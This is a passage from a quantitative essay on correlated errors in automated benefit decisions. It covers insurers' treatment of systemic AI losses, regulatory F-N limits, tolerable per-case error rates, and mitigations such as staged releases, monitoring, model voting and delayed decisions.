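Keller and Sarin tested the conflict with a story about 100 islanders and a limited supply of serum. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. The participants gave up almost no predictability for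 a much fairer distribution, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unnamed person to save 99 others or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. One hundred approved of the sacrifice, which makes exactly one death certain. Keller and Sarin later got the opposite result, with 42 of 53 people preferring the independent risks.

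Keeney's conflict occurs when the only way to narrow the spread is to put more of the risk on fewer people. An operator who removes a shared fault need not face it. Claimants in the caseworker office and the program office have the same 0.1% chance of a wrong decision, so an operator could move from one arrangement to the other without making their risks less equal.

A different argument from equality does favour correlation. If a program is wrong about everyone or no one, all claimants end up in the same position. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is known to be defective. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one will die. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that all survive. Each person's risk is 25% either way, but when they fly together there is almost no chance that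 some will have to mourn the others, so concentrating the deaths does less harm here.

Most benefit claimants are strangers, and do not gain in this way when their decisions go wrong together. A bad year can also create a new inequality between them. In the repair example, if 5,000 decisions go wrong in one year, 2,000 people get theirs corrected and 3,000 do not.

### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

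The way insurers price concentrated losses gives some evidence of what concentration costs. Suppose an insurer pays 1 unit for every wrong decision. It expects to pay 1,000 units a year, whatever the correlation. To cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of years, it needs another 74 units in reserve if errors are independent, but about 3,600 if ρ is 0.001. If its investors want a 10% annual return on this reserve, the premium has to rise by about 7 units in the first case and 360 in the second.

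In this example, the harm to claimants grows in proportion to the number of failures. The insurer charges extra to keep money available for a bad year, which it would need to do even if it didn't dislike risk for its own sake. The charge therefore measures a real cost to whoever has to cover the total, but it isn't evidence that each claimant suffers more. A national government can often borrow cheaply after a bad year, so it may reasonably care less about this cost than a small company that would go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

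Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list independence between losses as one of six conditions for insuring a risk. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that the only truly new problem was the dependence of many companies on a few foundation models. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, November 2026) reports a similar warning from Aon about failures at major technology providers.

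Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued an exclusion for claims arising from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has its own. Allen (2026) calls this trend a retreat in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The exclusions are only partial evidence that insurers are worried about correlated losses, because one as broad as Verisk's also removes cover for a single chatbot's mistake. Insurers may simply find AI losses hard to predict. Leung and colleagues also worked from public statements, so they can't tell how insurers would treat an actual claim.

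In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend more specifically that insurers explicitly cover AI losses in general but exclude those caused by the failure of an AI model provider, which they consider uninsurable for now. According to the report, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could produce correlated claims from a large part of an insurer's customers. The contributors include employees of insurers, of Aon and of a specialist AI insurance company, so they know the market well but also have an interest in its growth.

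*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, distinguishes "concentration", in which companies depend on the same provider, from "correlation", in which separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data or designs (as reported in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). This correlation is between systems and is not ρ. In both cases, failures could spread across entire industries (University of St.Gallen, 2026, *AI Resilience*).

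The researchers sort AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. At the other extreme, governments may have to share the cost of systemic losses whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. The researchers treat rising premiums, reduced limits on cover and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

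The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, and does not forecast losses. The study shows what experienced insurers worry about, which is weaker evidence than a record of claims. Its example of a shared failure, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not directly involve AI.

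Other insurers seem less worried. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber insurance applies to AI rather than excluding AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, according to Trout and colleagues. They think AI risks are currently becoming harder to insure, but expect that cover worth billions could be available by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and models of catastrophic losses.

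These signs are consistent with accumulated AI losses that are still low or manageable. One would also expect to see them before a rare shock, since an insurer can learn little about such a shock from its recent claims. A limit on each policy caps what the insurer pays to one customer but not the number of customers who claim in the same year, so it does not solve the problem.

Insurers' reactions could make a large loss even more harmful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover in the same way. This is a scenario rather than an estimate from data, but it shows how harm could grow much faster than the number of failures.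 Many small losses spread over the years would give insurers no reason to withdraw all at once.

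## What per-case error rate keeps the worst year within a set limit?

In the repair example, an office could correct 2,000 failures a year, and every failure beyond that did much more harm. Its operator might therefore want the yearly total to exceed 2,000 in at most 1% of years. The tolerable error rate is the highest p that satisfies:

P[S > L] ≤ ε

L is the limit on the yearly total (2,000), and ε is the accepted probability of exceeding it (1%). The per-case error rate needed to meet this limit depends on how the errors are correlated, and in some systems no reduction in everyday errors is enough to meet it.

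### Official limits on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries face a similar problem, and many use an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill n or more people, for each n. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set one such limit in its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on ministers' judgement that the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE applies the limit to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works, and warns that it may not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

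HSE also limits each person's risk of death, to one in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Neither limit can replace the other. Suppose 500 people live beside a chemical works, and an accident expected once in 10,000 years would kill them all. Each person's risk is exactly at the personal limit, yet the accident could still be far too likely for its size.

To judge that, the limit of 50 deaths has to extend to other numbers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites to treat it as one point on a line. The general formula for such lines is:

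F(n) ≤ C / n^k

F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths, C sets the height of the line and k sets its steepness. The HSE guidance assumed a k of 1, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. This line allows an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years, so the accident in the example is five times too frequent. TU Delft's textbook page *Safety Standards* calls a line with a k of 1 risk neutral and one with a k of 2 risk averse. With a k of 2, an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare.

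Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is stricter. The July 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets a whole-site limit of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people through radiation, counting deaths long after the accident. That is a tenth of what the HSE line would allow. The figure may change, because ONR (2026) intends to update its risk framework after a government expert panel reports on which nuclear risks are tolerable.

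An operator could draw a similar line through 2,000 failures in one year in 100. With a k of 1, the line would also allow 20,000 or more failures in one year in 1,000. But Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, an invented system with 2,100 failures in one year in 100 and none in other years breaks the limit, because the line allows 2,100 or more only one year in 105. That system averages 21 failures a year. A second invented system follows the line exactly, from 2,000 failures up to the whole caseload of a million, and passes, although it averages about 144 failures a year.

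Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the expected harm from accidents. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE similarly told inspectors to rely mainly on the expected number of deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. Minimizing expected harm is better for comparing two systems, but it requires an operator to know how harm grows with the number of failures. An operator that doesn't know this can still base a limit on something it does know, such as how many cases its staff can repair, as long as it doesn't treat every system below the limit as equally good.

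### At most 2,000 failures in the 1-in-100 year

Let m be the average yearly total, N × p. If errors are independent, the 1-in-100-year total is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the standard deviation is close to √m. The highest acceptable average therefore satisfies:

m + 2.33√m = 2,000

This is a quadratic equation in √m, and its positive solution is:

√m = (−2.33 + √(2.33² + 4 × 2,000)) / 2 = 43.6

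The average can be as high as about 1,900 failures, so the highest tolerable error rate is about 0.19%. The running example's rate of 0.1% easily meets the limit.

The beta-binomial model has no such formula, but an operator can try different error rates in statistical software until the 1-in-100-year total equals 2,000. With ρ fixed at 0.001, a rate of 0.1% gives a total of 4,600. Halving the rate to 0.05% lowers the total only to 3,320, and a rate of 0.02% gives 2,200. The total falls to 2,000 at a rate of about 0.016%, or 162 failures in an average year. This is about a twelfth of the rate that would meet the limit if errors were independent.

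The result depends partly on the shape of the beta distribution. A logit-normal distribution with the same ρ allows about 0.023%, so the beta distribution is the more cautious of the two here. An operator who doesn't want to assume any shape can use Cantelli's inequality, which puts the 1-in-100-year total at no more than 9.95 standard deviations above the average. With a ρ of 0.001 the variance inflation is 1,001, so the standard deviation is √(1,001m), or 31.6√m. The condition becomes:

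m + 9.95 × 31.6√m = 2,000

The solution is an average of about 39 failures, or an error rate of 0.004%.

These calculations require an estimate of ρ, which may be poor. An error rate of 0.002% or lower meets the limit whatever the correlation. At 0.002%, failures average 20 a year, and if the total exceeded 2,000 in more than 1% of years, those years alone would bring the average above 20. No higher rate is safe for every possible correlation, because all the failures could occur in slightly more than 1% of years, as in the worst case that Fontana and colleagues calculated.

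It would be hard to show that a system's error rate is as low as 0.002%. A fault that causes 10,000 failures one year in 500 averages 20 failures a year, which is the whole allowance, and a few years of testing would probably miss it.

### Ten million decisions

If the caseload grows to ten million a year, the operator has to decide whether the limit should grow with it. The HSE limit stays the same regardless of output because it applies to a major industrial activity as a whole, so a larger site is not allowed more deaths for producing more. A benefits office that hires more staff to repair errors as it expands could reasonably raise its limit to 20,000, but one with a fixed number of staff would have to keep it at 2,000.

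| Assumption about errors | One million decisions, limit of 2,000 | Ten million decisions, limit of 20,000 | Ten million decisions, limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.190% | 0.197% | 0.0190% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.001 | 0.0162% | 0.0162% | 0.0008% |
| Any distribution with ρ = 0.001 | 0.0039% | 0.0039% | 0.0002% |

When the limit grows with the caseload, the allowable error rate rises slightly if errors are independent, because the yearly total varies less relative to its average. Under the beta-binomial model, the allowable rate stays the same, because extra cases don't average out a shared error rate.

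If the number of cases grows tenfold and the limit stays at 2,000, the tolerable rate for independent errors falls to a tenth of its earlier value, which still allows about 1,900 errors in an average year. In the beta-binomial model, the rate falls to a twentieth, and the average number of errors per year has to fall from 162 to 82. When errors are correlated, an operator who plans to expand without adding repair staff therefore has to cut the error rate by a larger factor than the number of cases grows.

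(The last figure in the table doesn't come from Cantelli's inequality, which would require an average of only 4 failures a year. An average of 20 is enough for any correlation.)

### A stricter level or a different measure

The operator could keep the limit of 2,000 but accept only a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. It could also limit expected shortfall, so that the worst 1% of years average no more than 2,000 failures. The next table gives the tolerable error rates for one million decisions. All but the first row use the beta-binomial model.

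| Error correlation ρ | 1-in-100-year total | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | 1-in-1,000-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190% | 0.188% | 0.187% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109% | 0.096% | 0.082% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0162% | 0.0066% | 0.0020% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0082% | 0.0020% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.032% | 0.0020% | 0.0032% |

If errors are independent, the choice of criterion hardly affects the tolerable error rate. But with a ρ of one in 1,000, moving from the 1-in-100-year to the 1-in-1,000-year total cuts that rate to an eighth. The rate for the 1-in-1,000-year total is also less certain, because it depends on a part of the distribution for which there is even less evidence. The logit-normal distribution would allow a rate of 0.0038% for that total, nearly twice as much as the beta distribution.

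The last row of the table can mislead an operator who looks only at the 1-in-100-year total. By that measure, a ρ of one in ten allows four times the error rate that a ρ of one in 100 does, but most of the damage at the higher ρ lies beyond the 1-in-100 level, as in the earlier example with a ρ of 1. The 1-in-1,000-year total also leaves out damage beyond its own level, so expected shortfall is the safer criterion for an operator who suspects a rare and very large fault.

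### Fewer errors, but the same worst year

All these solutions hold ρ fixed while p falls. Since the variance of the yearly error rate is ρp(1 − p), this assumes that the variance due to shared causes shrinks in proportion to p. That could be roughly true of a new program that is better in every respect, but many improvements are narrower. For example, clearer forms might prevent the independent errors that occur in any ordinary year without making a faulty update less likely or less harmful.

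The common-shock system described earlier makes 857 scattered errors a year, and one year in 50 a shock adds about 7,143 more. The table compares removing nine tenths of the scattered errors with removing the shock.

| | Average yearly total | Error correlation ρ | 1-in-100-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 8,000 |
| Nine tenths of scattered errors removed | 229 | 0.0044 | 7,230 |
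| Shock removed | 857 | 0 | 930 |

Removing scattered errors cuts the error rate by 77% but the worst year by only about 10%. The correlation rises because the shock now causes a larger share of the errors. Even with no scattered errors, the 1-in-100-year total would be about 7,140. An operator who put the new error rate into the beta-binomial model but left ρ at 0.001 would expect a worst year of about 2,340, less than a third of the true figure.

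Removing the shock lowers the error rate by only 14% but brings the worst year below half the limit. A buyer comparing the two improved systems by error rate would choose the one whose worst year is far more dangerous.

Nuclear engineers face a similar limit when they install spare equipment. According to ONR's draft principles, spares protect against independent failures but not against design, software or maintenance errors that affect all of them, so these shared errors limit how reliable the whole system can be, however many spares it has. For fleets of AI agents, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a common shock creates a floor on expected shortfall, and that only preventing the shared harm or reducing dependence on the shared model can lower that floor.

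Limiting the per-case error rate is therefore enough only if errors are very close to independent, or if the rate is so low that no correlation could matter. For one million decisions and a limit of 2,000 errors, even a ρ of about 7 in a million lowers the tolerable rate by a tenth, from 0.19% to 0.171%. With any greater correlation, the operator also needs to limit how often shocks happen and how large they can be.

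### Dividing the limit between scattered errors and shocks

Suppose the operator allows an error rate of 0.1% in ordinary years. Scattered errors then average 1,000 a year and exceed 1,100 in fewer than one year in 1,000. Under the limit of 2,000, that leaves room for up to 900 failures a year from shocks. Larger shock totals would usually break the limit, so they must occur in no more than nine years in 1,000. The two probabilities then add up to at most 1%, which keeps the 1-in-100-year total within the limit.

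But this division places no limit on the size of the rare shocks. It would allow a fault that got all million decisions wrong one year in 200. The operator could limit such shocks by also requiring that the total exceed 20,000 no more than one year in 1,000, as on the line with a k of 1. This extra requirement matters for systems with one dominant weakness, but it makes little difference to a system with a smooth distribution of error rates. With a ρ of 0.001 and the tolerable rate of 0.016%, the beta-binomial model puts the total for a 1-in-1,000 year under 4,000.

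Expected shortfall leads to a simpler division that accounts for size from the start. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a shock with probability q that adds M failures contributes M × q/0.01 to the average of the worst 1% of years, provided that q is at most 1%. If m is the average number of scattered errors, the limit becomes:

m + 100 × q × M ≤ 2,000

For shocks that occur more often than one year in 100, the condition is m + M ≤ 2,000. Both formulas ignore chance variation in the scattered errors. Allowing for it requires a further margin of just under 100 failures in these examples. The next table shows how large a shock can be.

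| Yearly probability of the shock | Largest shock if scattered errors average 1,000 | Largest shock if scattered errors average 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

Below one in 100, a shock ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, the same trade-off as on the line in the HSE guidance. The table also shows that if an operator halves scattered errors, shocks can be only 50% larger.

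A real system can suffer several kinds of shock, such as faulty updates, corrupted data and wrong instructions. The operator can add their contributions, because the expected shortfall of a sum is never greater than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. If scattered errors average 1,000, the limit allows all the shocks together to cause an average of 10 failures a year. The operator might assign 4 of these to updates, 4 to data and 2 to instructions. An update that fails one year in 500 could then cause up to 2,000 extra failures.

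The split is a matter of judgement, but ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) advise that no single type of hazard should contribute disproportionately to the overall risk. They also warn against "cliff edges", where a small change in the assumptions greatly increases the harm. A limit on the 1-in-100-year total has such an edge at a shock probability of one in 100. Expected shortfall changes gradually, but it still depends on the estimate of q. If the operator puts the probability of a shock at one in 1,000 and it is really one in 500, the shock's contribution doubles. An expected shortfall planned at 2,000, half of it from that shock, would then be 3,000.

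An operator who can't list every possible fault can instead limit how often faults of each size may occur. The ONR draft sets limits of this kind for radiation doses to people outside a site. Accidents that give someone a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert may happen up to once a year, and each tenfold increase in dose cuts the permitted frequency to a tenth. A similar scheme for shocks could divide the allowance of 10 failures a year equally among four size bands.

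| Extra failures caused by a shock | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 year in 400 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 year in 4,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 year in 40,000 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1 year in 400,000 |

Shocks at the top of any band cause an average of 2.5 failures a year if they occur at the highest permitted frequency. Shocks that add fewer than 100 failures count towards the ordinary allowance.

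No operator could verify these frequencies from its own records, but it could more easily control the size of a shock. If a safeguard reliably prevents shared faults from adding more than 900 failures in any year, a system with an ordinary error rate of 0.1% stays within the limit of 2,000 however often the faults occur, so the operator does not need to know q.

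## Which measures reduce the worst year?

The size of a shock is a product of three numbers:

Extra failures = decisions per day × extra share that fails × days until someone stops the fault

The number of days is the exposure window. An operator can shorten it without knowing what the next fault will be.

### Stopping a fault sooner

A million decisions a year is about 2,740 a day. A fault that makes an extra 5% of them wrong adds 137 failures a day. If an ordinary year has 900 failures, a limit of 2,000 allows 1,100 more, which the fault would produce in about eight days. A fault that adds one percentage point, as in the program office, would take 40 days, and one that makes every decision wrong would take less than ten hours. The limit applies to the whole year, so two 5% faults in the same year would reach it after about eight days combined.

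The next table assumes that the 5% fault occurs one year in 50.

| Days until the fault stops | Average yearly total | 1-in-100-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,064 | 9,120 |
| 30 | 982 | 5,010 |
| 8 | 922 | 2,000 |

Cutting the window from 60 days to 8 lowers the average by 13% and the worst year by 78%. An operator who judged faster detection by the average alone would probably consider it a poor investment.

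An average window of eight days is not always enough, because some faults last longer than average. Suppose the fault occurs one year in 20 and its length follows an exponential distribution with an average of eight days. About 37% of faults last more than eight days, and the total exceeds 2,000 in 1.8% of years. The operator has to cut the average window to five days to bring that down to 1%.

Random checks can find such a fault quickly. Suppose staff review 25 randomly chosen decisions a day and raise an alarm when they find two errors within a week. Ordinary errors would cause about one false alarm a year. The 5% fault would trigger the alarm in less than two days on average, after roughly 220 extra errors. A fault a tenth as severe would take about 17 days to find but would cause only about 240 extra errors. The damage is similar because staff review about one decision in 110, so the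 program has made about 220 errors by the time they find two. Doubling the reviews would roughly halve the damage.

The exposure window includes the time it takes to fix a fault after detecting it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of one of its faults in 2026. At 137 failures a day, another week would add 959 failures to the first 220 and push the year over its limit. An operator who can return to the previous version before finding the cause avoids most of that delay.

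Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar problem for AI agents, where a monitor has to detect a fault before it causes harm. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 checks to confirm the drift. At ten checks a second, that takes about 3.5 seconds, which leaves time to stop the agent. At one check every 30 seconds, it would take more than 17 minutes.

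Extra monitors catch errors sooner only if they use different information. According to Nagaraj and Lee, a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because an error in the log affects all five. If every monitor only counts how often a coding agent deletes files, none will detect a switch from deleting test files to deleting live ones.

Slowing decisions also limits a shock. HMRC did this by capping new cases at 50 a week, but an office that has to decide a million claims a year can't do it for long.

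### Trying an update on 1% of cases

In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of the cases. Suppose an update contains the 5% fault and the operator sends it a random 1% of claims for two weeks. It decides about 384 claims and gets about 20 wrong, where the old version would probably get none wrong. If staff check these decisions as they go, they will almost certainly withdraw the update. Running it at full volume for those two weeks would have caused about 1,900 extra failures.

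If nobody checks, errors surface only when claimants appeal, 60 days after the decision. The trial ends after two weeks with no known errors, and the update goes to everyone. On day 60 the trial's errors begin to surface, at 1.4 a day on top of the usual 2.5. If the operator reacts that day, the update has already caused about 6,300 extra failures. Waiting two more weeks, until appeals from the full release begin to arrive, raises the total to about 8,200, the same as with no trial.

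Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a computer can check software automatically and that software errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Benefit claims are closer to legal work, so an operator who wants a useful trial has to pay people to check the decisions, although 384 claims is a manageable number.

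A trial this small can still miss a milder fault. A fault that adds 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate would cause 3,000 extra failures in a full year, but a version with that fault has a 22% chance of making no errors in the trial. A single error would also be weak evidence of a fault, since a sound version has a 29% chance of making at least one. If the operator then runs the new version on 10% of claims for another two weeks, the faulty version makes about 15 errors, compared with three or four for a sound one. If the version is faulty, this second stage causes about 12 extra failures.

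Staged release does not protect against faults introduced by something other than the release. A corrupted data feed or a misread change in the law can affect every claim on the same day.

### Splitting the work among several systems

An operator could also divide the claims equally among K systems. The yearly total then depends on the average of their yearly error rates. If each rate has variance v and any two rates have correlation r, the variance of the average is:

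(1/K²) × [K × v + K(K − 1) × r × v] = v × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With five systems and an r of 0.6, the factor is 3.4/5 = 0.68. The standard deviation of the shared part is multiplied by the square root of this factor, about 0.82, so it falls by only about 18%.

This r differs from both the error correlation ρ and the between-system correlation. Two programs that never fail on the same claim can still have a high r if both get worse in the same years. Tests of AI models on a fixed set of questions therefore don't measure r.

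The formula also applies to averages of several estimates. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives it for AI agents that all estimate the same quantity. Ross and colleagues use it for traders, but the correlation of about 0.48 between their trading models is for trades, not yearly error rates. If r were that high, even an unlimited number of systems would reduce the standard deviation by only 31%.

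The next table gives the 1-in-100-year total, to the nearest hundred, for a million decisions with an error rate of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.001 within each system. It assumes that the average of the rates follows a beta distribution.

| Number of systems | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 3,700 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 2,300 | 3,100 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
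| Unlimited | 1,100 | 2,700 | 3,600 |

Splitting the work among unrelated systems has the same effect as redrawing the error rate several times a year. Nine unrelated systems would meet the limit of 2,000. If r is 0.6, no number of systems would meet it, and two systems with an r of zero do better than any number with an r of 0.6. An operator with two or three systems should therefore make them less alike before adding more. Updating them in different months is a cheap way to start, but they would still share data and rules.

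Splitting the claims among several systems can raise the 1-in-100-year total, the usual measure of the worst year, even when the split is an improvement overall. In the earlier example, a shock occurs one year in 200 and raises the total from 929 failures to 15,100. With five unrelated systems, each shock affects only a fifth of the claims, but the chance that at least one system has a shock rises to about one year in 40. The 1-in-100-year total increases from 1,010 to about 3,800 because shocks now occur more often than one year in 100. Expected shortfall, the average total in the worst 1% of years, falls from 8,060 to about 3,900. If the office can repair 2,000 failures a year, the average number left unrepaired each year falls from about 66 to 44.

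### Letting several models vote on each case

The systems could instead all decide every claim, with the majority decision taking effect. Liu and colleagues use the same simple model of this as *The Six Sigma Agent*, in which all the voters share one outcome with probability ρ′ (the between-system correlation) and otherwise err independently. If each voter has an error rate of p, the vote's error rate is:

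ρ′ × p + (1 − ρ′) × (error rate of an independent vote)

More voters shrink the second term towards zero but leave the floor of ρ′p unchanged.

*The Six Sigma Agent* aims for 3.4 errors per million actions, a standard from manufacturing. Solving its formula for the highest correlation that meets this target gives:

ρ′ = (0.0000034 − error rate of an independent vote) / (p − error rate of an independent vote)

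With thirteen agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote fails about once in a million if their errors are independent. The highest tolerable correlation is therefore about 0.00005. With eleven agents, the vote misses the target even if errors are independent, so no level of correlation is tolerable, including the 0.99 that the paper gives.

The paper's estimates of the correlation ρ′ are far above the tolerable level: 0.42 for repeated answers from one model, 0.18 when the answers are made more random, and about 0.08 for models from different families. Even at 0.08, the floor is 4,000 errors per million. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million in its trials, so its error model, its estimate of the correlation or that reported rate must be wrong.

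Voting can greatly reduce the average number of errors while barely reducing the errors from the worst faults. Take the system that makes 857 errors in an ordinary year and 7,143 more in a shock year, which comes one year in 50. Suppose three such models vote on every claim and their ordinary errors are independent. Four in five of each model's shocks come from its own updates, so the other two models outvote it and only about 14 errors remain in such a year. The other shocks come from corrupted data that all three models read. These occur one year in 250 and make all three models wrong on the same 7,143 claims, so voting does not correct those errors.

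| | One model | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | 1,000 | 31 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1% of years) | 8,070 | 2,870 |
| Total in a year with corrupted data | 8,000 | 7,150 |

The average falls by 97% and expected shortfall by 64%, but a year with corrupted data is only 11% better.

Running several models also reveals some faults through their disagreements, even when nobody knows the right answers. For decisions with two possible outcomes, two of these models would normally disagree on about five claims a day. A faulty update to one of them would raise that number to about 24 on the same day. Corrupted data that misled both models in the same way would cause no extra disagreements.

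Some designs pass votes up through several layers of agents, because one agent can read only a limited number of messages. Liu and colleagues prove that this helps only if each layer strengthens a weak majority more than errors in the messages weaken it. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.6, fewer than about 8% of messages can misreport the vote. Above that level, each extra layer brings the result closer to a coin toss. Their evidence consists of mathematical proof and simulations that use the same assumptions.

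### When nobody can undo the decision

Stopping a fault doesn't repair the decisions it has already spoiled. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection after the act cannot reduce irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recover, and that only prevention can. In their model, an operator can invest in review, in reversing harm or in prevention, which means making an action impossible. Enough review and reversal can bring recoverable harm down to zero, but the model assumes that neither affects the irreversible part. Suppose an irreversible event has a probability s of at most 1 − τ and costs at least D. The expected shortfall in the worst share 1 − τ of cases is then at least:

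D × s / (1 − τ)

In the example, D is $50,000, s is 0.594% and the share is the worst 1%. Expected shortfall is therefore at least about $29,700 however much the operator spends on review, which is above the operator's limit of $2,500.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it is weaker if review can stop irreversible acts. If review blocks a share b of them, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − b. The actual expected shortfall in their simulation was about $148,000, because most of the irreversible losses were well above $50,000. Review would have to block more than 98% of the irreversible acts to meet the limit. In another simulation, reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful actions they examined but couldn't examine them all at busy times, and about 660 irreversible events per million sessions got through. All these figures are illustrative.

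Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version for agents under continuous monitoring. If irreversible acts are instantaneous and occur at a constant rate Λ that no intervention can change, the probability of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever the monitors do. But when decisions share a fault, the operator also cares how many acts follow the first. If a fault causes 137 irreversible failures a day, switching the program off after three days instead of 30 spares about 3,700 people. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a constant rate and switching the program off reduces the rate to zero.

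Many wrong decisions about benefits are at least partly reversible. HMRC automatically restored thousands of Child Benefit payments within weeks, and Michigan later refunded people it had wrongly accused of fraud. But a refund years later doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A wrong decision that is reversible in its first week can become irreversible after a few months, so early detection reduces irreversible harm even after the decision has been made.

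An operator can also delay the point at which a decision takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can work if an act takes longer to become final than the operator needs to detect and stop it. They give settlement delays and confirmation steps as examples, and count them as prevention because they change what the agent is able to do. HMRC's second rollout has such a delay, since claimants now get a month to respond before their payments stop. If decisions take effect after d days and the operator finds the fault and cancels all pending decisions after t days, the number of people harmed is:

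Extra failures per day × (t − d), or zero if t is less than d

If the 5% fault lasts 40 days, a 30-day delay reduces the number of people harmed from 5,480 to 1,370. The delay also gives the operator about 38 days, instead of eight, before the total reaches 2,000.

The delay also holds up correct decisions, so it suits decisions to stop a payment better than decisions to start one. It helps little without detection. Michigan's fault lasted about 22 months, so at a steady pace of decisions, a one-month delay would have spared only about one in 22 of the people harmed.
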